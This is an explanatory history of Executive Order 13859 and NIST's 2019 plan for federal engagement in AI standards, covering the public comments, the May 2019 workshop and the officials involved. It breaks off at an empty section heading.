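# Executive Order 13859 and the drafting of NIST's August 2019 AI standards plan

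## What the executive order asked NIST to do

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. It created the American AI Initiative, the federal government's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) at the time. Section 6(d) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce, 180 days to write a plan for how federal agencies should take part in developing technical standards for AI. NIST's resulting plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, is dated August 9, 2019.

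The Initiative covered much more than standards. The order's official text, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), set out five principles and six objectives, then assigned tasks to agencies. Agencies that perform or fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets. All agencies had to look for data and models that they could open to outside researchers, and six had to favor AI, where appropriate, when allotting time on their high-performance computers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI regulation. The order also covered fellowships and training, and called for an action plan, possibly classified, to protect the American lead against foreign rivals. The Select Committee on AI, part of a White House science council, coordinated the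 Initiative.

### Technical standards and who writes them

NIST took its definition of a standard from a guide by two international standards bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Under the guide's definition, a standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can use repeatedly. Those who write it must reach consensus, and a recognized body must approve it. As an example, the plan describes test methods that NIST devised for emergency response robots so that buyers could compare models by the same measurements. A committee of the standards body ASTM International was turning those methods into published standards.

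The order does not define technical standards, but Congress had already defined them in law as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". A performance-based standard specifies the result a product must achieve, while a design-specific one specifies how to build it. OMB's longer definition includes vocabulary, test methods, data formats and labeling, and excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A company's published AI principles are therefore not a standard, but a procedure for handling ethical concerns while designing a system could be. The engineers' association IEEE had such a document in draft.

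In the United States, private organizations write most standards. Companies, universities, government agencies and others send experts to committees, which debate a text until they reach general agreement. The results are called "voluntary consensus standards" because nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. NIST contrasted this system with countries where the government manages standards work centrally and uses it to support domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace".

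Two documents set out federal agencies' duties toward this system. The first, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. President Bill Clinton signed it on March 7, 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*. Agencies must also consult these bodies and join in their work when doing so is in the public interest and fits the agency's mission, authority, priorities and budget. An agency may use another standard if the consensus one would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must then send OMB an explanation.

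The second document tells agencies how to apply the first. The Office of Management and Budget, in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), listed five features that make a body a voluntary consensus body:

- openness to interested parties
- balance, so that no single interest dominates the decisions
- due process, with notice of meetings and time to review drafts
- a way to appeal on procedure
- consensus, which means general agreement and not necessarily unanimity

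The Circular gives agencies considerable discretion. "Impractical" covers any standard that would fail to serve an agency's needs or be less useful than another. Agencies keep full authority to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable. However, if a consensus body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, an agency should not write its own and should take part in that body's work or at least monitor it. Agency staff on a committee participate on equal terms with other members. They may vote, chair committees and sit on boards, but should avoid even the appearance of undue influence.

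A voluntary standard can later become binding on companies if an agency copies it into a regulation that covers them or a purchasing contract they want. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires members to base their product regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. An international AI standard could therefore limit what governments may later require of AI products, which gives them a reason to take part early in drafting it.

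### Why the President wanted standards for AI

The order gives several reasons for developing AI standards, and they are somewhat in tension. Section 1(b), one of the order's five principles, gives an economic reason. It says the United States "must drive development of appropriate technical standards" and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment, so that new AI industries can arise and existing industries can adopt the technology. Section 1(d) does not mention standards, but it adds the aims of public trust and protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values".

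Under section 2(d), one of the order's six objectives, agencies should ensure that technical standards make AI systems less vulnerable to attack. The standards should also serve the government's own priorities, which the order lists as innovation and the public's trust and confidence in AI. Agencies should then develop international standards "to promote and protect those priorities". The President did not rank these aims. A standard that requires heavy security testing may slow the adoption that section 1(b) is meant to speed up, and the order contains no rule for settling such a conflict.

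"Ensure" also implies more control than agencies have. Under the Circular, an agency can join a standards committee, make proposals, argue for them and perhaps vote, but it cannot decide what the committee adopts. A body that let one government decide would fail the Circular's test of balance. Since section 6(d) requires the plan to be consistent with the Circular, the order is most sensibly read as asking agencies to work for such standards from inside the existing bodies. Section 1(b) is easier to reconcile with the private system because "the United States" can include American companies.

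### The assignment in section 6(d)

Section 6(d) formally assigns the task to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the Director of NIST. The Secretary had 180 days, until August 10, 2019, to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards "and related tools" to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". NIST was to lead the work, with participation from other agencies the Secretary considered relevant.

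NIST was the obvious choice because it already coordinated federal, state and local standards activities with those of the private sector, as required by statute. Agencies that depart from consensus standards also report their reasons to OMB through NIST.

The order leaves much of the vocabulary in the assignment undefined. Section 9 defines only two terms, "open data" and "artificial intelligence". It equates AI with "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" and lists examples ranging from research on core techniques to data sets and standards. That definition works for counting government spending, but it gives standards writers no test for whether a given product is an AI system. NIST had to supply its own working description of AI as software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions or carry out tasks that call for human-like abilities such as perception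 and planning.

The order does not define "reliable", "robust", "trustworthy" or "related tools". It is therefore good evidence of what the President assigned but poor evidence of how NIST would interpret the assignment. For example, NIST had to work out, with whomever it chose to consult, whether a trustworthy system had to be explainable or only accurate and secure.

The President was more specific about contents. The plan had to include three things.

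The first was "Federal priority needs for standardization of AI systems development and deployment". This can mean either the standards agencies need for the AI systems they buy and run, or the standards the government thinks the country needs most.

The second was a list of sorts: the "standards development entities in which Federal agencies should seek membership". The purpose of joining was to establish or support American technical leadership roles. This is the most concrete of the three items, and the one that sits least comfortably with the Circular, under which each agency decides on participation according to its own mission and budget. There were already several candidates. ISO and IEC had set up a joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42, in October 2017, and IEEE had been running a series of projects on the ethical side of AI since 2016. (NIST's final plan listed such bodies but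 deliberately singled none out for priority.)

The third item called for analysis of "opportunities for and challenges to United States leadership in standardization related to AI technologies". The order did not ask for a budget, a timetable or the names of agencies that should lead particular tasks.

Section 6(d) required NIST to develop the plan in consultation with the Select Committee "as needed", and with the private sector, academia, non-governmental entities and other stakeholders "as appropriate". Those qualifiers let NIST decide whom to ask, how, and how much weight to give the answers. Section 6(b) was stricter with OMB, which had to publish a draft of its regulatory memorandum for public comment before finalizing it, "to help ensure public trust". The order set no such requirement for NIST's plan. NIST could have complied with the text of section 6(d) by holding some private meetings,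 but it went further by holding a public workshop and publishing both a request for information and a draft of the plan.

### A plan for agencies, with no rules for companies

Section 6(d) called for a plan for how agencies should participate in standards bodies. It did not require NIST to write any AI standards, and it imposed no duties on companies. Section 6 addressed regulation separately, through OMB's memorandum and the follow-up plans that regulatory agencies had to submit to OMB.

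The plan had limited force, even for agencies. Under section 8, agencies "shall" implement the national security action plan once the President approves it. Section 6(d) contains no such requirement for NIST's plan, so the order left open who, if anyone, had to carry out NIST's recommendations. Agencies were still to pursue the general objective in section 2(d), but only within existing law and available funds. Under section 10(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a group that felt NIST had ignored its views could not have sued based on the duty to consult.

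The order still appears to be in force in late 2026. In July 2026 AGORA, a public tracker of AI laws and policies, listed it as enacted, in *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)* (2019). AGORA lists President Joe Biden's main AI order, of October 2023, as defunct, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and on January 23 ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it. The text of the January 23 order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does not mention the 2019 order. Trump built on the January 23 order in December 2025 with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. An order of September 29, 2026, makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump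 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

### From February to August 2019

The 180 days were tight for a process with several rounds of public input. NIST published its request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on day 79. That left 101 days to collect comments, hold the workshop, draft the plan, take comments on the draft and finish it. The deadline, August 10, fell on a Saturday, and NIST submitted the plan the day before.

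| Date in 2019 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | 0 | President Trump signs Executive Order 13859 |
| February 14 | 3 | The order appears in the Federal Register (volume 84, page 3967) |
| May 1 | 79 | NIST's request for information appears in the Federal Register |
| May 30 | 108 | NIST holds its public workshop |
| May 31 | 109 | Deadline for comments, according to the request for information |
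| July 2 | 141 | NIST publishes a draft plan for comment |
| August 9 | 179 | NIST submits the final plan |
| August 10 | 180 | The deadline in section 6(d) |

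## The May 2019 request for information and the comments it drew

NIST published its request for information in the Federal Register on May 1, 2019 (volume 84, page 18490), and invited comments from companies, researchers, agencies and anyone else with relevant knowledge.

The request covered a very broad range of technologies. Its description of AI, which NIST later used almost word for word in the plan, gave examples ranging from automated vehicles to voicemail transcription. In a footnote, NIST added that it wanted information on anything the government or other interested parties might consider AI.

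Respondents could also define "standards" as they wished, provided they made their meaning clear. The AI company OpenAI (2019) used it to mean agreed techniques for assessing what an AI system can do in a given application, along with reference data and simulators. UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that tries to make AI systems beneficial by design, applied it to professional habits too, such as whether researchers discuss the harm their work might do. Commenters who disagreed about "AI standards" were therefore sometimes using the term differently.

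NIST suggested 18 topics, in three groups:

- the state of standards and tools, including whether organizations were meeting needs in time (topics 1 to 8)
- US leadership, including where the country led and where it lagged (topics 9 to 12)
- federal priorities, including whether the policy of private-sector leadership was adequate (topics 13 to 18)

None of the topics mentions ethics, fairness or bias. Topic 8 comes closest, with "trustworthy aspects" of AI, for which NIST's examples were accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness. Commenters who wrote about ethics mostly raised the subject unprompted.

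NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a second notice published on June 4, extended the comment deadline from May 31 to June 10 because multiple interested parties had asked for more time. Comments closed 22 days before NIST published the draft plan on July 2.

### The 97 comments

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* has 97 entries. Only 32 date from May 31, the original deadline, or earlier, and 40 date from June 10, the extended deadline, including those from Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA. Some of the later commenters would presumably have met the original deadline if it had not been extended.

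Companies and trade associations sent more than half of the comments. They included banks, insurers, carmakers, consultancies and defense contractors as well as technology firms. Standards bodies such as ASTM International and SAE International also commented. The American National Standards Institute, or ANSI (2019), which represents the United States on the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI (SC 42), responded on behalf of its members. The rest came mainly from university researchers, think tanks, professional societies, advocacy groups and private individuals, and the list includes no labor unions. Two came from inside the federal government, one from an office of the Department of Homeland Security and one from a Food and Drug Administration employee.

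Some commenters appear in more than one of the 97 entries. One software trade association has three entries, and Ron Rudnicki of the research company CUBRC is named on four. A single entry can also represent many people or companies. IEEE-USA (2019) represents IEEE's members in the United States, about 200,000 engineers, scientists and allied professionals. The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2019), represents more than 65 large technology companies.

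Commenters also select themselves, and organizations that employ people to follow federal notices are much more likely to respond. The comments are good evidence of the arguments NIST received, but not of how common each view was among AI developers, let alone the public.

The comments are weaker evidence of influence, since NIST may already have held the views they expressed. However, the final plan quotes at length from the comments of IEEE and the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology think tank, so NIST at least found their wording useful.

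One passage in NIST's plan also closely matches ITI's comment, without attribution. ITI wrote that many existing data standards "can be used or evolved within the new context of AI solutions". The plan recommended making maximum use of existing standards and described them in nearly identical words. Coincidence seems unlikely, although another commenter may have sent NIST the same sentence. The match does not prove that ITI changed NIST's position, because federal policy already favored existing consensus standards.

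### How far government should lead

Few commenters wanted the government to take standards writing away from private bodies. They disagreed about how strongly it should steer.

ITI wanted the least government direction of standards work. It argued that agencies should sit on standards committees because the government is a major buyer of technology, but that industry should decide which standards to develop and in which bodies. It warned the government against designating particular bodies for AI work, even though section 6(d) required NIST to say which ones agencies should join. But ITI also recommended that NIST focus on established international bodies and identified SC 42 as the main one for AI, which was not entirely consistent with that warning.

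Microsoft saw a larger role for NIST, saying it could bring experts together to find gaps in existing standards, preferably through SC 42. But it said NIST "should avoid becoming a standards-setting organization". Microsoft favored a standard for managing the risks of AI, but said it should come from an international body and not from NIST alone.

Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, also wanted the private sector to lead. It asked the government to provide access to large federal data sets, set clear research priorities, and hold meetings on explainability and accountability modeled on NIST's earlier work on privacy and cybersecurity.

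The Center for Data Innovation thought the U.S. government had to be more active because of China. It cited WAPI, an encryption standard incompatible with those used in other countries, which China made mandatory for wireless devices in 2003. China had since become more involved in international standards bodies, and the Center feared China might use them to disadvantage foreign firms.

ITI was less worried, arguing that the procedures of international bodies prevent any one country or company from gaining a strategic advantage, and that proposing a standard first brings no reward. It therefore urged governments to resist talk of "winning the AI standards race". Microsoft said that countries whose governments mandate specific standards have tended to become less competitive.

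Neither side offered much evidence. WAPI was a national standard, so it shows that China was willing to use standards as a trade barrier at home, but not that it could get such a standard through an international committee. ITI assumed in its reply that fair procedures work as intended, but a country that sends more experts and submits better-prepared proposals may still gain an edge under them.

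IEEE-USA argued that because no single organization controls the American standards system, the federal government should help guide it and make sure it meets the public's needs. Agencies could do so, IEEE-USA said, by favoring products that comply with good standards and by bringing in small firms and civil rights groups. Its model was the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of annual evaluations that NIST has sponsored since 1992. The conference's tests of document-search software gave courts the data they needed to approve such software for legal discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, even though the conference does not write standards.

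In a joint comment, several research groups led by the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) made an economic case for government involvement. They argued that companies invest in standards when customers, regulators, insurers or courts reward them for it. Basic research on AI safety brings few such rewards, so the standards companies ask for will fall short of what society needs. The groups judged existing federal policy adequate without new regulation. Under that policy, agencies could fund safety research and announce that future government contracts would require compliance with standards.

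The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners also warned of side effects. Companies might use compliance as an unofficial defense against lawsuits, owners of key patents might profit, and small companies might struggle with the cost. They suggested technical assistance or subsidies for small companies, but not weaker standards.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI proposed that anyone deploying an AI system in the United States be required to publish an analysis of its possible harmful side effects, much as builders file environmental impact reports. It also wanted companies whose AI software reaches very large numbers of Americans to have to pay for outside studies of its effects on users, such as addiction or loss of attention. It reasoned that developers know the most about their products but have little short-term incentive to warn of harms. These requirements fell outside the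 scope of a plan for federal agencies, but the Center also suggested that the government demand safety and transparency in the AI it buys, which was much closer to the assignment.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, challenged private leadership of standard-setting more directly. It considered NIST "ideally situated" to run open processes, which might include a broader range of interests than industry-led ones. It also objected to standards that people cannot freely read, citing an IEEE draft as an example.

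Microsoft relied on OMB Circular A-119 to argue the opposite, that agencies should join the work of consensus bodies and not duplicate it. IEEE-USA thought the existing bodies could become more inclusive by training and mentoring newcomers from outside technical fields. Both are reasonable answers on who should write standards, but neither addresses the objection about access. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company complies with a standard they cannot read.

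### Whether ethics belongs in technical standards

Microsoft argued that society and government should set ethical norms, through laws, policy and stated principles, and that the engineers who build AI "should not define these norms for the world". Standards would then help companies follow the norms and show that they had done so. Microsoft still wanted its proposed risk management standard to cover ethical subjects such as fairness and transparency.

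For the norms, Microsoft pointed to the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019 with American support. Under these principles, AI should respect human rights and democratic values, and people should be able to challenge its results. EPIC (2019), a privacy advocacy group, also urged NIST to implement the OECD principles, but saw them as a starting point. It also wanted NIST to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI, a human rights document supported by more than 250 experts and 60 organizations.

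Google (2019) explained why such principles are hard to turn into specifications. Fairness, for example, has no standard definition. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender could approve both groups at the same rate or approve each in proportion to its repayment rate, and people disagree about which is fairer. Google listed its recommended practices on fairness, explainability, privacy and security, but said that some might not be suitable for standards.

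The projects IEEE-USA listed suggest one way around this problem: standardizing the process and leaving the outcome open. IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias, P7003, set out methods for developers to certify how they had worked to address bias. P7000, the draft on ethical concerns in system design, took the same approach. A committee can agree on such steps without settling what fairness is, but a company could follow every step and still release an unfair system.

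The Center for Democracy & Technology instead argued that the law already sets the norm in some fields. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lending policies that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group, and it requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. But there was no reliable way to test AI systems against such rules. The Center proposed that NIST work with the agencies that handle housing and employment discrimination to develop tests for these unequal effects.

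The Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledged that testers often lack data on race and that statistical guesses about it can be inaccurate. It also argued that testing must continue after a system goes into use. The Center agreed about pre-release testing with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that Microsoft had helped to found, and cited the Partnership's comment as calling for checks for harm to "underrepresented, vulnerable, and marginalized populations" before deployment.

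The Center for Human-Compatible AI saw a more fundamental problem in how engineers define success. Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective that their designers supply. Because people cannot state their goals completely, a system that is very good at pursuing the stated objective may do serious harm. The Center's example was social media software that learns to maximize clicks. It was working on an alternative called an "assistance game", in which the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. That uncertainty leads it to defer to the person, and even to let itself be switched off. If the Center was right, Microsoft's division of labor is too simple, because engineers make ethically important choices whenever they specify an objective. However, assistance games were still a research program, and the Center was only beginning to extend them to cases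 with several people and machines.

In the plan, NIST reported broad agreement that societal and ethical issues must factor into AI standards, but wrote that "it is not clear how that should be done". It also questioned whether the science was ready.

### Whether the field was ready for standards

ITI argued that a technology must develop before anyone tries to standardize it, and urged governments to resist efforts to speed up the process. Business Roundtable also warned against premature standards for "still nascent applications".

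The argument against setting standards too early is stronger for some types of standard than for others. Microsoft distinguished three types: foundational standards, which settle matters such as terminology; interoperability standards, which let different systems exchange data; and management standards, which set out how organizations should govern their work. Its warning about acting too early applied mainly to interoperability, where a premature choice can lock an industry into a poor design. Shared vocabulary carries less of that risk. ITI accepted much of this, since it too said that industry needed standards for basic concepts and management practices.

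Microsoft also thought it too early to put significant resources into standards for particular sectors. It wanted the foundational work done first and expected SC 42 to complete it that fall. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners gave a later date, March 2021, for publication of the SC 42 standard on concepts and terminology. By that schedule, waiting for the foundational work would have taken nearly two years.

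IEEE-USA did not want to wait for standards on AI in medicine and law, where mistakes can harm people's health or take away their liberty, and it asked NIST to prioritize them. It listed 17 IEEE projects in development, two of them on medical AI. Google suggested a compromise on explainability in which NIST would define its possible forms and levels, and other agencies or bodies would decide which level a given application needs.

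OpenAI acknowledged that technical experts did not yet agree on what would count as a standard for assuring that an AI system is safe. It described its unpublished work on virtual worlds full of hazards, in which a simulated agent must complete a task without causing damage. Researchers might one day agree on a set of such worlds and use them to test agents before deploying them, for instance in a factory.

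OpenAI proposed that NIST build an "AI Safety Testbed" with computing power, a small robotics facility and a set of safety tests open to everyone. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners independently suggested a national AI testbed within NIST. They also listed standards that committees could consider, including graded levels of explainability and a checklist for researchers to complete before they implement a system. They favored standards that specify results over those that prescribe a design, so that the standards would not keep the technology from changing.

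The Center for Democracy & Technology judged that there was plenty to standardize in machine learning, but that more general forms of AI were not yet ready. One candidate in machine learning was the "datasheet", a document that records where a data set came from, what it is suitable for and its known biases.

The Center for Data Innovation instead used the argument about readiness to argue against regulation. It said policymakers were rushing to write rules for AI without agreed ways to measure what the rules would require. A law that demands transparent algorithms, for example, first needs a definition of transparency and a way to measure it. The Center therefore wanted NIST to put technical standards ahead of oversight. Its point about measurement is fair, but not all oversight must wait, because, as Microsoft noted, laws against predatory lending already applied to lenders that used AI.

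The Center for Human-Compatible AI considered delay the greater danger. It argued that standards would always come after the damage as long as companies and researchers did not have to disclose possible harms. In the plan, NIST acknowledged that standards set too early may rest on too little technical understanding, and that those set too late may fail because dominant companies have already built their infrastructure around something else.

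## The May 2019 workshop and the officials behind the plan

NIST held its public workshop on May 30, 2019, at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, 72 days before the plan was due. NIST counted about 215 people in person and 210 on the webcast, from companies, universities, federal agencies, standards bodies and other nonprofits. NIST staff had publicized the workshop through other organizations. For example, Carnahan (2019), in *NIST RFI on Federal Government Engagement in AI Standards*, asked the standards body OASIS to tell its members about the workshop and the request for information.

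NIST was still receiving written comments at the time of the workshop. It had at least 34 of the eventual 97 by June 4, according to Romine's *NIST AI Activities* (2019), a slide presentation by the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Many commenters could therefore have followed the workshop before they wrote, so the workshop's influence is hard to separate from that of the comments. For example, a comment dated June 10 may repeat something its author heard on May 30.

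### The draft outline and the six-stage model

NIST wanted participants to help it produce an annotated outline of the plan. It gave them a one-page version to start from, NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019), dated May 24. The outline had five parts:

- the assignment and NIST's approach to it
- criteria and priorities for federal engagement
- a vision for AI standards, including definitions and the characteristics of trustworthy AI
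- existing and planned standards
- recommendations for the government and for the "AI community"

The outline consisted only of headings, so participants could suggest what belonged under each one but had no proposals to accept or reject. None of the headings mentioned ethics. Two matched the titles of the breakout sessions, which would have made it easy for NIST to fit the discussion into the plan.

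The final plan covers most of the same subjects, but its recommendations are only for the federal government, which is closer to what section 6(d) of the order required. Romine's slides record that participants "discussed and annotated the outline", but neither the slides nor the final plan reproduces the annotations, which would be the most direct evidence of what the workshop changed.

NIST also presented a model that divided the use of AI into six stages. An attendee from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a standards body with experience in data collection and processing, described it in NISO's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019):

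1. data collection and processing
2. model
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. decision or prediction

NIST asked the morning panel and breakout groups whether the model helped them see where different types of standards might fit. For instance, a standard for recording the origin of data would belong to the first stage, and one for tracking errors after release would belong to the fifth. Other subjects are harder to place, such as bias, which can enter a system through its data but become visible only in its decisions.

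In the final plan, NIST grouped standards into nine subject areas, including metrics, safety and risk management. It kept the broader idea that standards should cover a system's whole life cycle. The available accounts do not record whether participants had criticized the six stages.

### What the panelists said

The workshop's two panels had nine speakers, including the moderators. Four worked for federal agencies or the White House, four for companies and one for a think tank. None came from a university, a standards body or a civil rights group, although people from such organizations could speak in the breakout groups.

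The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), organized the morning panel with NIST. Joshua New, an analyst at the Center, moderated. On its event page, *What's Next in Standards Setting for AI?* (2019), ITIF described skeptics' fear that AI was a "Wild West" and said that industry and government were already moving to establish robust standards. The cable network C-SPAN broadcast the discussion.

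Nextgov's report on the morning session, *Developing Standards For AI Won't Go Like Past Technologies*, quotes three of the speakers at length. Walter Copan, the director of NIST, opened the workshop by connecting it to the AI principles the OECD had approved eight days earlier. He said the next task was to translate "these aspirational principles into actionable and measurable solutions". This assumes that the principles can be measured, but Google's written comment gave reason to doubt that fairness can be.

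Copan also spoke about public concern over AI. Edwards (2019) reports in *NIST Holds Workshop for AI Standards Development Effort; Walter Copan Quoted* that Copan said standards were meant to reduce agencies' vulnerability to threats and build public confidence. These are two of the aims in section 2(d) of the order.

Lynne Parker, assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), spoke about foreign competition. She said that most earlier inventions in computing had come from American companies, so those companies also supplied most of the people who discussed technical standards. She said the country could not assume this would keep working just because "it's worked out well for American companies in the past".

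Parker proposed a fairly modest remedy, which was to keep the open, voluntary, consensus-based process but be "more intentionally proactive" in promoting it, so that American ideas would have "an equal footing". This put her between the Center for Data Innovation, which had warned about China in its written comment, and the trade association ITI, which was less worried. Nextgov's report gives no example from Parker of an AI standard on which American companies had already lost ground.

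Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's corporate standards group, agreed that conditions had changed but did not think other nations would "beat us by standardizing first". He thought influence would depend on the ideas that engineers and other contributors offered.

Matusow also argued that no "magical standard" could define ethics, because the French, the Saudis and the Australians see it differently. A standard that exported one country's ethics, he said, would "get ignored by everybody". He favored good engineering practices that could support ethical choices anywhere. Engineers could build statistical models to track bias in how data is collected and categorized, for example, but trained ethicists had to start the discussion of what is fair.

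This is a good argument against a single international standard for ethics, but a weaker one against ethical requirements for the AI that American agencies buy, since those would not need French or Saudi agreement. The final plan matches Matusow's view that specialists should handle such questions, but he may not have persuaded NIST, since IEEE-USA had also asked for people from outside technical fields to take part.

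The afternoon panel discussed which AI standards federal agencies needed. Dan Chenok of IBM's Center for The Business of Government moderated. The other speakers were Rob High, an IBM chief technology officer; Timothy Klein of the Department of Transportation; Bakul Patel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); and Jon White, a health technology official at the Department of Health and Human Services.

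Neither Nextgov nor NISO reported what the afternoon speakers said. But in the final plan, NIST presented two documents from their agencies as examples for others: the Department of Transportation's report on automated vehicles and the FDA's proposed framework for medical software that changes as it learns. NIST may have learned of this work from the panel, or it may have invited the speakers because it already knew of the work.

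### What the breakout groups wanted

Participants split into six groups, one for each color on the room list in the draft agenda, NIST's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019). The groups met for 55 minutes in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reconvened after each round to compare notes. If the people in the room split evenly, each group had about 36 members, or about a minute and a half per person in a 55-minute session.

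The NISO attendee found the breakouts more interesting than the opening panel. All the panelists wanted to balance standards with innovation, which the attendee thought reflected a political climate of "low-to-no regulation". The breakout groups brought together people with more varied views and went into more detail.

Ethics produced the most agreement. NISO reported a strong desire for government agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to technical ones, so that the technical details would not undermine the ethical aims. For example, a rule that a lending system must be fair accomplishes little if the system is tested only for overall accuracy.

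The groups and Matusow agreed that technical work should follow from ethical choices. But the groups wanted agencies to write ethical standards, while Matusow doubted that a standard could define ethics. NIST did not adopt the groups' proposal in the final plan. It classed standards on societal and ethical matters as "non-technical" and said they could inform policy and human decisions.

Human oversight was another major topic. Participants thought that AI systems might be able to verify compliance with some technical standards themselves, but that people would have to oversee standards based on outcomes. The groups also debated what should count as a standard. Suggestions included data formats, measures of bias, and licenses for the people or algorithms that judge whether a system is fair.

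NISO's account is valuable because it describes discussions that the news report left out, but it is one person's impression. The attendee could have sat in only one group at a time and would have relied on the plenary sessions to learn what the others discussed. The account also contains a small error, grouping New with Parker as a voice of government.

### How NIST was connected to the White House

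The Select Committee on AI, which NIST had to consult as needed, belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. The Council had three groups working on AI, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019):

- The Select Committee consisted of the heads of the main agencies responsible for AI research. It set the overall direction.
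- The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee consisted of agencies' AI leaders and administrators. It carried out the Select Committee's assignments and handled policy issues, including standards.
- The AI R&D Interagency Working Group consisted of research managers and technical experts. It reported to the subcommittee.

NIST officials sat on the top two bodies. Copan was a member of the Select Committee. Romine and Parker co-chaired the subcommittee with officials from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, according to the *June 2019 Minutes* (2019) of NIST's outside advisory committee. Romine could therefore consult the White House simply by talking to Parker, and informal contact of that kind leaves few records.

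The final plan shows traces of the subcommittee's influence. According to a footnote, the text on several related tools "stems from discussions" among the subcommittee's member agencies. NIST also recommended that the subcommittee, which Romine helped lead, appoint a coordinator for AI standards.

The White House research plan, released on June 21, also shares some wording with NIST's plan. Both say that "the ability to understand and analyze the decisions of AI systems" is limited today. The research plan adds the ability to measure accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, where NIST wrote "trustworthiness". The match suggests that the drafters shared text, but it doesn't suggest that the White House dictated it. The subcommittee was responsible for the research plan, so the sentence could have come from NIST.

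NIST led the work on the standards plan, and its staff are the named authors, although the order makes the plan part of a presidential initiative. Some people outside government treated it as a White House product. In *White House Issues Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Technical Standards*, Wright (2019) told computing researchers that the White House had issued the plan "through" NIST.

NIST also had an interest in the plan. Eight months before the order, Romine had briefed the advisory committee on NIST's AI program in *Fundamental and Applied Research and Standards for AI (FARSAI)* (2018). By June 2019, the President had proposed cutting NIST's budget by about a third while giving priority to a few fields, including AI. A plan that called for more federal work on AI standards and measurement suited NIST's expertise and might help protect that work.

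### The named authors and the officials' later work

NIST's publication record lists Elham Tabassi, Lisa Carnahan, Michael Hogan and Matthew Heyman as authors. It does not list their individual contributions. Carnahan, a computer scientist in NIST's Standards Coordination Office, copied Hogan on her message to OASIS.

Tabassi, acting chief of staff of Romine's laboratory, was the contact person for the request for information and gave the welcome at the workshop. Federal News Network interviewed her after the plan came out and called her the plan's lead author. She said AI standards should not be "over-prescriptive", because that would stifle innovation. She also said that a patient and a technician need different explanations of an AI system's reading of a brain scan. The plan too favors performance-based standards over prescriptive ones, but several commenters had also recommended this.

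The subcommittee later chose Tabassi as the government's AI standards coordinator, a job the plan had proposed, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress* (March 2022). She also led NIST's program on trustworthy AI, and NIST (2022) listed her as the opening speaker at a workshop on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations.

Parker later directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office and then the AI Tennessee Initiative at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. She also represented the White House at the first meeting of the National AI Advisory Committee in May 2022, as a committee member recalled in a Brookings transcript (2023). Copan was still on the Select Committee in December 2020, according to an archived NIST web page. The same page lists Romine as a member of the subcommittee.

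### Discussions that left no public record

In the final plan, NIST reported "contacts and discussions" with members of the Select Committee, other agencies and the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which coordinates agencies' approach to standards in general. It gave no dates, names or details of what anyone said. The advisory committee's minutes list topics that came up after Romine's presentation, such as the difficulty of understanding neural networks, but not who raised them or whether anyone commented on the plan.

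Romine's timetable shows when private discussions could have affected the text. NIST planned to send a draft to federal agencies on June 19 and release it to the public on July 1, giving agencies 12 days to request changes before the public saw it. NIST then planned to submit the final report for "clearance" on July 30. The slides do not identify who had to clear it.

An agency could therefore have had a passage removed before the public draft appeared, and comparing the July and August versions would not reveal it. The available records also don't show who settled particular disagreements, such as how to handle ethics. NIST did, however, post a copy of the July draft, *A Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards* (2019), under a file name suggesting that a reviewer at the Transportation Security Administration had sent it back.

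## How the July draft became the August plan

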